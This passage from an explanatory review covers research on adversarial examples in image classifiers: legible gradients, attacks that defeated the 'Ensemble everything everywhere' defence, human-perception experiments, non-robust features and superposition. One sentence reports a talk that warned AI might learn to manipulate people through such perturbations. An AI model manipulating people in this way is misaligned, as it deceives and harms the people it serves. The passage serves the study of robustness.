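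It also offers an ordinary reason for the noise in standard models. Sensitivity to changes that never occur in photographs cannot help a network classify photographs, so it is not a sign of a hidden concept. But the experiments probably overestimate how much of the noise comes from such sensitivity. The researchers estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, and compression tends to lose faint detail. Some of what they counted as off the surface may have been faint patterns that occur in real photographs and predict their labels, as in the relabelling experiments.

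### Fort's multi-resolution models

If robust models have legible gradients, the converse might also be true. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have such gradients and found that they resisted attacks significantly better, and that making the gradients more legible made the classifiers more robust.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, worked from a similar hypothesis, that a model will be robust if the adversarial attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Fort presents the work as a small version of the alignment problem. People can't say exactly how they recognise a tortoise, so they teach a machine to do it with labelled examples. The machine then agrees with people on nearly every ordinary picture, but an attacker can easily find pictures on which they disagree. Fort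 expects similar failures when people try to convey their values to more general AI systems, and argues that researchers should solve the easier problem in vision on the way.

The method imitates the eye, which moves constantly and takes in most of a scene at low resolution. The network receives each CIFAR picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise, small shifts and slight changes of colour and contrast. The method also uses the network's middle layers. When an attack makes the final layer label a dog as a car, classifiers attached to earlier layers mostly still label it a dog. A voting rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that a single overconfident layer cannot determine the result.

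Attacks on the combined model produced recognisable images of the target class. The model appeared to keep about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks at an ε of 8/255, without any adversarial training. This was close to the accuracy of the best models of the time.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of that robustness was illusory, because the randomness and the voting rule had made the gradients a poor guide for an attacker. They attacked a copy of the model that simply averaged the layers' predictions, averaged the gradients over many random versions of each picture, and then tested the resulting pictures on the original model. They used the publicly released version, which had scored somewhat lower than the models in the original paper.

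| Data set | No attack | Standard attacks | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 47.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from a 2025 revision, which corrected a bug that Fort had found in the first version. The bug had allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. Even at the permitted size, some successful perturbations were recognisable, including one that added dog-like features to a cat, while others weren't. Zhang and colleagues noted that an earlier defence, ME-Net, had also combined legible gradients with little robustness. The finding by Ganz and colleagues is therefore only a tendency, since a model can have legible gradients and still be highly sensitive to changes that people cannot interpret.

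Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked standard models, changing only how they searched for perturbations. They built each perturbation as a sum of layers, ranging from a few large blocks of colour down to single pixels. Attacks of this kind on ordinary pre-trained classifiers and on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, produced recognisable images. The argument from gradients had assumed that standard models respond to something other than what people see. This result suggests that they also respond to recognisable shapes, and that an unrestricted search misses those shapes because it can raise the score faster with fine, noise-like changes.

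### Changing the gradient and keeping the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a more basic objection: two classifiers can agree on every picture and still have different gradients. A classifier first gives each class i a score fᵢ, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(fᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Suppose we add the same function of the picture, g(x), to every logit:

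exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g)·exp(fᵢ) / (exp(g)·Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

∇ₓ(fᵢ + g) = ∇ₓfᵢ + ∇ₓg

The first line shows that the probabilities, and therefore the predictions, stay the same for every possible picture. The second shows that the gradient of each logit changes by ∇ₓg, which can be anything we like. For example, if g were a weighted sum of the pixels whose weights are large and form a picture of a teapot, the logit gradients would look like a teapot for every photograph and every class.

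*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses a network called VGG19 to demonstrate the problem. Heatmaps are meant to show where in a photograph a network found evidence for its answer, in this case a football. After the network was changed in a way that left its probabilities intact, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner instead, while those based on the probabilities stayed the same.

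The derivation is correct, but it does not apply to the 2018 pictures by Tsipras and colleagues, which show the gradient of the loss. The loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so g cancels out. The derivation does apply to the pictures by Kaur and colleagues, because they followed the gradient of a logit. This gave more convincing images than following the gradient of the loss.

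Srinivas and Fleuret make a separate argument about loss gradients. Suppose a ripple, a·sin(mx), is added to the loss. If a is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. The ripple would hardly affect a robust model's resistance to attack, since it could add at most 0.002 to the loss increase from any perturbation, but it would make the model's gradient very noisy. So a robust model can have an illegible gradient, which need not reflect anything important about how the model classifies.

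Nobody suggests that ordinary training adds teapots or deliberate ripples, but Srinivas and Fleuret mention a more everyday source of noise. When a network is very confident of the right answer, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so small accidents of training can dominate the picture of the gradient.

They also proposed that real gradients have structure because a classifier's logits can act as a rough model of what pictures in each class look like. The logit gradient then points towards more typical members of the class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with an extra loss term that either improved or damaged this implicit model. They then used each network's gradients to generate pictures from random starting points, and measured how often an independent classifier recognised the intended class.

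| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Hidden model improved | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Hidden model damaged | 74.9% | 16.4% |

None of the generated pictures looked realistic. But the share that were recognisable differed by a factor of more than four between the two networks in the last rows, which classified photographs about equally well. This shows that training can change legibility a great deal with little effect on accuracy. It does not prove that legibility is independent of the features a network uses, because networks with equal accuracy may use different features.

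### From a picture to a concept

A gradient picture can also mislead about what a classifier relies on. In the numerical example with one visible feature and ten thousand faint ones, the best classifier gives the visible feature a weight of about 2.2 and each faint feature a weight of 0.06. On a typical item, the faint features together count for about eight times as much as the visible one. But the gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, so a picture of it would show one bright spot, 37 times stronger than anything around it, and a viewer would conclude that the classifier relies on the visible feature. A gradient shows the effect of changing each pixel separately, and non-robust features get their influence from many pixels acting together.

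More recent research measures likeness to human vision in several ways. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models' robustness with their scores on many tests of resemblance to biological vision. The average score was only weakly related to robustness, but tests of whether a model responds to texture or shape predicted it strongly. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) examines models that learn both to classify pictures and to model what they look like. It compares them with people on judgements of similarity, uncertainty about difficult pictures, generalisation to new ones, and which parts of a picture matter for the answer. Its title refers to a "sweet spot" between the two kinds of learning. A model may match people on one of these measures but not another, so a legible gradient does not show that it matches them on all.

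Even an accurate gradient picture shows only how a model responds to one photograph, whereas a concept has to apply across many. The test in which the same feature appeared from every starting point comes closer to showing a concept, as does Shah's check on whether stripes stay on the animal. But both concern robust models, and both depend on someone recognising something in the result. Whether people in general see the likeness has to be tested with human subjects. A concept that people lacked would look meaningless in a gradient picture, but so would sensitivity to changes that never occur in photographs, or the small accidents of training in a very confident network. The noisy gradients of standard models are therefore compatible with alien concepts but provide little evidence for them.

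## Tests of whether people can perceive the same signals

Psychologists can directly test the second claim in Krueger's argument, that people cannot perceive the patterns classifiers rely on. Several groups have shown people images made to fool classifiers and found that the images affect their responses, but in three very different ways. People may be able to guess which label a machine gave, a perturbation may slightly sway their choices, or they may see a different object. Only the third result would mean that an attack works on people as it does on a network, and so far researchers have produced it only with robust models.

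### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight online experiments, most with 200 people. The main ones used fooling images, which are artificial patterns, rather than altered photographs, that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. AlexNet, for example, labelled a round golden blob "bagel". Participants knew a machine had named each picture, and they guessed its answer at their own pace. When they chose between AlexNet's label and a random one, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance.

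For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many people scored above chance, which was usually more than 80%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this number can be high even when agreement is slight. In one experiment people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, so someone guessing at random would match the network about once. The original method counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that standard, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

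| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight images for one label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | Two labels | 73% | 50% |
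| Computer models of objects with altered surfaces | Two labels | 60% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network was above chance throughout, but uneven across images. Nearly all of it came from a subset of the images, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 fooling patterns, people matched the network no more often than they would have by guessing.

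Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments. In one, every label shared some visible quality with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, compared with 50% in a second group that saw random alternatives. Each group had 100 people. The network had picked its label from a thousand with more than 99% confidence. The researchers also made new static-like images with a standard method. Agreement on these was at chance, and no single image scored above it. Agreement was little higher for images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way, so people won't necessarily see what many networks agree on.

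These experiments show that people can often use colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels. They have little bearing on non-robust features, because most of the patterns were easy to see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda image, and suggested that this might be due to the limits of human eyesight rather than human concepts. Dujmović and colleagues thought eyesight could not be the main explanation, because networks also fail when someone changes the colour of a picture or the pose of an object, and people can easily see those changes.

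Zhou and Firestone distinguished between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier cannot express this difference, because it must always choose from its list of labels. When AlexNet labels a golden blob "bagel", the label may mean only that the blob resembles a bagel more than anything else on the list, and most people would say the same. Because the classifier could not reject every label, a bizarre choice is poor evidence that it learned a bizarre concept.

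### Small shifts in people's choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues at Google tested people using real photographs and perturbations made with standard models. They showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing. The participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations were visible, with an ε of 32 brightness steps out of 255. The researchers designed them to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the pictures roughly as the eye does.

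People made more mistakes with these pictures than with ones where the researchers had turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. Turning it upside down makes it almost harmless to networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that appears to describe the same experiment, reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points. Some of the increase could have come from the perturbation covering up important parts of the animal. To check this, Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures for which both labels were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People still chose the target label more than half the time. The perturbations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look.

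Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered copies of the same picture side by side and said which was more like, for example, a cat. In the most careful version, the original picture showed neither a cat nor a truck. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the researchers sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Someone who just preferred the sharper or less distorted copy would choose it for both questions and score 50%.

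With an ε of 2, people gave the answer the perturbation targeted 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations did so 85% of the time. The human average for ε from 2 to 16 was between 55% and 57%. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about this work, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had his audience vote on one such pair and described the result as a warning that AI might learn to manipulate people.

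Someone who noticed the signal on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 52%, whereas the network's score corresponds to noticing it on about 71%. People may instead get a very faint impression on every trial, and the average score is consistent with either explanation. The effect is real but tiny in both cases. The perturbation influenced people's choices in a forced comparison, but those who saw a single altered picture made few errors in naming what it showed, even at an ε of 16.

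This is still the best evidence against the second claim in its strict form. The perturbations in the relabelling experiments had a strength of about ε = 2, and people can evidently detect part of the signal at that level. People also favoured the target when the perturbations were made with a single network, by about 1.5 percentage points for a convolutional network and 2.5 for a newer design based on self-attention. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on using perturbations that fool many networks at once, which could contain more of what people notice. In a direct comparison, people preferred the self-attention network's perturbations, which tended to follow the edges of objects more closely. At least some of what looks like noise is a faint change to the outlines of objects, which people also use.

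Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, made such outlines visible by averaging perturbations from many networks. They attacked each of 200 photographs with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. A single network's perturbation looked like noise, but when people saw only the average, with its contrast raised, they picked the object in the original photograph from 20 labels 81% of the time, against 5% for guessing. Twelve people judged each quarter of the images, and the researchers dropped the best and worst scores in each group.

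The shape that emerges is usually the original object with light and dark reversed, so the attack works partly by fading features that people also rely on. Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable features partly explain why networks learn from wrongly labelled pictures. Their evidence here is weaker, because those pictures were perturbed towards a different class, and features of the new class appeared only in examples with similar animals, such as a Siamese cat that acquired a tiger's stripes. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, they found that the networks' perturbations tend to cancel out when averaged. Averaging also reveals only what many networks have in common, and a person looking at one altered photograph cannot see the average.

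### Perturbations that change what people report

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found far larger effects by using robust models. It measured perturbations by their length, as in the relabelling experiments, but on larger pictures of 150,528 numbers each. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart on this measure. The perturbations had a length of up to 30, or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps per number if spread evenly. Random perturbations of that size do not affect people's judgements.

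In the experiment, 119 people saw pictures online for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine kinds of animal.

| Perturbation of length 30 | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| Made with a robust model, away from the correct label | About 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal |
| Made with a robust model, towards a chosen label | About 60% of answers matched the chosen animal (guessing gives 11%) |
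| Made with a standard model | Almost none |
| Partial blend with a photograph of the chosen animal | None above baseline |

Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference, so haste did not explain these mistakes, unlike those in the first Google experiment. The perturbations generated with the robust model used small changes to add features of another animal to the picture, and people reported seeing that animal. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a robust model did to be equally disrupted, so the match was not exact.

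This is a test with human subjects, which the pictures of legible gradients lacked. It also encouraged Zack Davis, in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), to think that adversarial examples may be fixable. But it does not show that people perceive non-robust features. The robust model was trained on perturbations of length 3, and an attack ten times that size can succeed by changing features that count as robust. The comparison with standard models supports the second claim, because perturbations made using those models disrupted a standard network almost completely but barely changed people's answers. This is consistent with the Google result, since a choice among nine animals is too coarse to reveal a shift of two percentage points between nearly identical pictures.

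The same method can also help people learn to classify images. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used robust models to strengthen the features of a picture's correct category. The study taught beginners to distinguish four kinds of moth, labelled with unrelated Greek names so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. It ran similar lessons on skin lesions and colon tissue. In one kind of moth, the model's changes enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. Learners who trained on strengthened pictures, with easier examples first, later beat chance on new, unaltered photographs by a margin 33–72% larger than that of learners given ordinary training.

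This result tests concepts more directly than a report about one picture does, because people applied what they had learned to new cases. It suggests that people can learn to use the cues in robust models, even cues they did not use before. However, the improvement came from the order of the examples as well as the altered pictures, and biologists and doctors had already defined the categories.

### Where people and robust models draw the line

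People may be able to see the features a robust model uses without grouping pictures as it does. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tests this with images on which robust models disagree. Taking two models at a time, the researchers searched the output of an image generator for pictures that the models confidently labelled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". They collected 1,008 such pictures, and 60 people chose between the two labels with no time limit.

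The four models used in the search matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The models' average had to be low because anyone who agreed with one model of a pair necessarily disagreed with the other. But a model that classified the pictures as people do would have scored about 86%, with the others scoring lower, and no model stood out in this way. Even where all ten people who judged a picture chose the same label, each model matched that label only about half the time.

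Seventeen other robust models that had no part in making the pictures provide a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Among these models, the more robust ones did not agree more closely with people. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only for images very close to real photographs, and these pictures are well outside that range.

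A model can respond to features people see and still categorize things differently than people do. This is closer to a difference in concepts than using a cue for "dog" that people can't see, because it concerns which things belong to the category. But the pictures were deliberately strange, and people had to choose between two labels even when neither fit.

Ordinary training can also close much of the gap, at least for handwritten digits, which are an easy case. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits on the border between two labels for various networks, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. At first, the correlation between one standard network's uncertainty about a digit and how much people disagreed about it was only 0.08. After further training on people's answers, it rose to 0.74.

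## Studies of what non-robust features are made of

The relabelling experiments show that some perturbations add patterns that predict the labels of real photographs. They do not establish how many perturbations do this or what the patterns consist of. Both questions matter for the third claim in Krueger's argument, that relying on a pattern people cannot perceive means having a concept they lack. If an attack exploits a flaw in one network, or a fine detail of something people can see, it gives no reason to think that the network has a concept people lack.

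### Adversarial examples with no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. An ordinary attack on a network f looks for a small change that lowers L(f, x′, t), the loss f would have if the target label t were correct. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and looked for a small change that lowers a sum instead:

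L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

Here y is the true label and fᵢ is one of the ten extra networks. The sum is low only if f gives the wrong label while the other ten still give the right one. An ordinary attack that turns "dog" into "aeroplane" might make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. The extra term discourages this, since the other networks would respond to the blue as well.

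Nakkiran then used both kinds of attack to repeat the experiment with fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10. These are the results for an ε of 8/255:

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Makes a newly trained network give the same wrong label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the relabelled pictures gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
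| Network trained on the relabelled pictures gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned to label dogs as frogs, as a person would have if taught from the same pictures. The perturbations had made the first network misclassify images almost every time, but they contained nothing that helps to recognise real photographs.

Nakkiran also made an artificial task with no faint patterns to find. Every picture is either all black or all white, apart from slight random noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand any perturbation up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test picture. To label one white picture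 differently from its neighbours, a network has to change its output steeply over a short distance, which an attacker can exploit. The network was still robust after a single pass through the training data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

The example also exposes a gap in the 2019 definitions. One can alter the feature "the picture is white" so that it gives the opposite answer on a set of pictures that never occur but are very close to ones that do. The altered feature predicts the label perfectly on real data and fails under attack, so it counts as useful and non-robust, even though the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran therefore considers the definition vacuous.

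Ilyas and colleagues replied that fixing such flaws would not remove all adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the trend they had found across architectures, where a new network learns less from attacks that transfer less well.

### Errors that come from high dimensions

A network trained on correct labels can still be vulnerable if it makes a few mistakes in a space with many dimensions. Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), using points on two concentric spheres. The classes differ only in their distance from the centre, so there is no hidden pattern to learn. Their networks could classify millions of random points correctly and still misclassify points close to typical ones.

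The reason is geometric. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on a cap covering one millionth of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, the cap consists of the points whose first coordinate is above about 0.21, which is 4.75 standard deviations from zero. Half of all points have a first coordinate above zero, so they are within about 0.21 of an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. In three dimensions, a cap covering the same fraction of the sphere would be about 1.41 away from a typical point. If the errors covered the same area in any other shape, they would be even closer to a random point on average.

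Photographs fill a small and uneven part of the space of possible pictures, so these distances do not directly apply to them. But the example shows that a slight imperfection in a classifier can be enough to give nearly every input an adversarial example close to it.

### Sorting the two kinds

Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to get perturbations without useful patterns, which suggests that ordinary attacks seldom produce them. Crawford and colleagues tested this in 2026 by measuring how other networks respond to an ordinary attack. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' predictions. They then calculated

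JSΔ = (distance between the average predictions for the original and altered pictures) / (typical distance between the average predictions for two real photographs with those two labels)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If an attack turns "dog" into "truck" and JSΔ is 1, the other networks' predictions have changed as much as they would between a real dog and a real truck. If JSΔ is close to 0, their predictions have hardly changed, and the attack has exploited something specific to the network it was made for. Crawford and colleagues call these cases adversarial bugs.

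The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that had a JSΔ below 0.10. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a method of training a network so that small changes to its weights do little harm.

| ε | Standard model | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
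| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

Most of the weakest successful attacks against a standard model were bugs, while nearly all the attacks at 8/255 changed something that other networks also respond to. The pattern was similar for street photographs of house numbers, where the share of attacks that were bugs fell from 35% at 3/255 to 1% at 16/255.

Two further tests suggest that the measure reflects a real difference. Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's training experiment with perturbations designed to leave the other networks unaffected. The new networks scored 11.3% with random relabelling and 7.8% with fixed relabelling, no better than guessing. They also flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered pictures at random, as they had done with photographs during training. After these changes, ordinary adversarial examples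 still received the attacker's label 95% of the time, but 86% of those designed not to affect the other networks received the correct label again.

Sharpness-aware minimisation further separates the two weaknesses, because it made bugs rarer without making the features that networks share harder to change. The perturbation needed to change those features had an average length of 0.38, the same as for a standard model, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. The relabelling experiments in 2019 allowed a length of 0.5, which is usually enough to change shared features.

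The 0.10 threshold is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds. The measure also cannot separate a pattern in the data from a weakness that all five networks have because they share a design and a training set, so the bug shares are better read as minimum estimates. The results also complicate the argument about concepts, because the smallest perturbations, which make the most striking demonstrations, are the least likely to involve a feature.

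### Small parts of recognisable things

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that when a perturbation exploits a useful pattern, the pattern is often part of something people recognise. A network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose or to a cat's whiskers. Such a detail predicts the label well but is small enough for an attacker to add or erase with a slight change. It looks meaningless by itself, but it occurs in photographs because the nose or the whiskers do. The alternative is that the network uses accidents of the data set unrelated to the visible animal.

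To decide between these, they combined the two experiments from 2019. They trained one network on pictures relabelled at random and another on pictures relabelled by a fixed rule, so that both had to rely on non-robust features. They then tested the networks on pictures built with a robust model, in which only robust features should predict the label. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, the networks should fail.

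| | CIFAR-10, ordinary pictures | CIFAR-10, built with a robust model | ImageNet-9, ordinary pictures | ImageNet-9, built with a robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 46.8% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 28.6% |
| Fixed relabelling | 21.9% | 14.3% | 38.3% | 24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The robust model in these columns was trained to withstand perturbations of length 0.5. ImageNet-9 is a reduced set of ImageNet photographs in nine classes of animal. The results with fixed relabelling are more informative, because this relabelling rules out the leakage of visible features that Goh had found. With it, the score was more than twice chance on ImageNet-9 but only a few points above chance on CIFAR-10.

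The test shows that rebuilding a robust model's features in a new picture also brings in non-robust patterns, but not that these patterns are literally parts of a nose or a whisker. Crawford and colleagues found that pictures of this kind still contain some non-robust features, which could have got in without belonging to any visible object. Still, the proposal fits two other results. When Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations, the outline of the original object became visible, and in experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations followed the edges of objects.

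Springer and colleagues also found that networks share robust features more widely than fragile ones. A standard network correctly labelled 58% of pictures when their features came from another standard model, but 80% when they came from a very slightly robust model (one trained on perturbations of length 1/16). Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label also transferred far better when the researchers made them with a slightly robust model. Fragile features therefore seem to differ the most from one network to the next. One would expect this if a dog's face has dozens of small, equally predictive details and each network learns a different selection of them.

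On this account, the network, like the experienced birdwatcher, uses a cue that people overlook, but the cue belongs to something they already have a concept of.

### Patterns that only one way of learning uses

All of these experiments trained networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a real feature should also help a network that learns from pictures in some other way. They compared ordinary training with three methods that need no labels:

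- Contrastive learning shows a network two altered copies of a picture, cropped and recoloured differently, and trains it to represent them alike.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains a network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to restore pictures that researchers have covered with noise.

Li and colleagues used networks trained on labels to build one set of pictures with robust features and another with non-robust ones. They trained new networks on each set by all four methods, fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and tested it on ordinary photographs. To compare the methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by what the same method reached with the original photographs. They used the lowest of the four results as the score for each set. For CIFAR-10, the score was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

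The same failure occurred in the other direction. A new contrastive network trained on non-robust pictures made with a contrastive model classified photographs with 60% accuracy, but a network trained on the labels reached only 19%. Adversarial examples transferred well between three designs of network trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design.

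Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compared them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in the training pictures of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class. The comparison goes too far, because nobody planted the non-robust features and they help the network label photographs it has never seen.

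There is also a simpler reason for the low scores. The non-robust pictures look like random photographs with an invisible change. A method that never sees the labels has every reason to represent the visible photograph and none to preserve a faint pattern that happens to match a label. Contrastive learning even trains the network to ignore slight changes of colour. So the results show that other methods do not pick up these patterns, which is different from showing that the patterns carry no information. The poor transfer depended partly on the form of the attack as well. An attack on the full contrastive objective only reduced a network's accuracy from 79% to 70%, but a stripped-down version reduced it to 33%. (A direct attack on the labels left less than 1%.)

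Even with these reservations, the study is directly relevant to whether such a pattern is a concept. A concept should be usable in more than one task, and the non-robust features in these experiments were useful mainly for the task that produced them.

### Interference between ordinary features

A more recent explanation is based on how networks store information. A layer represents a picture as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per number, and each feature has a direction in that space. If all the directions had to be at right angles, a layer with two numbers could store only two features. In superposition, the layer stores more features by using directions that are not all at right angles.

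Suppose a network has to keep track of fur, wheels and feathers with two numbers. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

fur = (1, 0)  wheels = (−0.5, 0.87)  feathers = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store a picture, the network multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's strength and adds the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored point and the feature's direction (the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers) and replaces any negative result with zero. A picture with only fur is stored as (1, 0). The readings are 1 for fur and −0.5 for each of the other two features, which become 0, so the network recovers the picture perfectly. This works whenever only one of the three features is present, and most features are absent from most pictures.

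Now suppose an attacker adds wheels and feathers at a strength of 0.5 each. The stored point becomes

(1, 0) + 0.5·(−0.5, 0.87) + 0.5·(−0.5, −0.87) = (0.5, 0)

The wheels and feathers cut the reading for fur by half, to 0.5, although the picture contains as much fur as before. Their own readings are −0.25, so they become 0, and the network registers neither wheels nor feathers.

With only three features, the attacker has to make large changes, but small changes are enough when many features overlap. If the attacker raises feature i by δᵢ, and its direction has a dot product of cᵢ with the target's direction, the reading for the target changes by the sum of the products δᵢ·cᵢ. A hundred features that each overlap with wheels by 0.1, each raised by 0.1, add 1 to the reading for wheels, which is as much as real wheels would add. The perturbation would contain small amounts of a hundred unrelated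 things and would probably look like noise to a person, even if people have names for all of them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on small artificial networks, following a 2022 proposal by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Each network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. The researchers controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because networks pack in more features when the features are rarer. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which makes networks less vulnerable, also reduced superposition, and in one comparison a standard network had about twice as much interference between its features as a robust one.

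Nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to approximate another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The approximations were more accurate for robust versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, than for the standard one, which they took as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last block of layers from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack works by slightly changing many features at once.

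Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason why the descriptions would be more accurate for robust models, but the account by Ilyas and colleagues implies one. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, so both superposition and the autoencoder's errors should fall.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could predict the attack itself. The input consists of several groups of numbers, and the correct label is the group with the largest sum. A network has to compress the groups into fewer dimensions than there are groups. To push an input from class j to class k as efficiently as possible, the attacker should change each input number i in proportion to

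vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

where v is the direction the network gives to a number or class. An input number that has nothing to do with either class still changes if its direction happens to overlap with the difference between theirs. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the attacks that a standard search found had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it was 0.92. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all.

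The perturbations looked arbitrary, as they do in photographs, even though every input number in this task is plain evidence for one class. The task has no unfamiliar features, so an unintelligible perturbation does not have to come from an unintelligible feature.

The task also gives a different explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the groups of numbers varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 18% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring groups tended to occur together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 94% transferred. Networks can therefore share a weakness because the data led them to store ordinary features in the same way.

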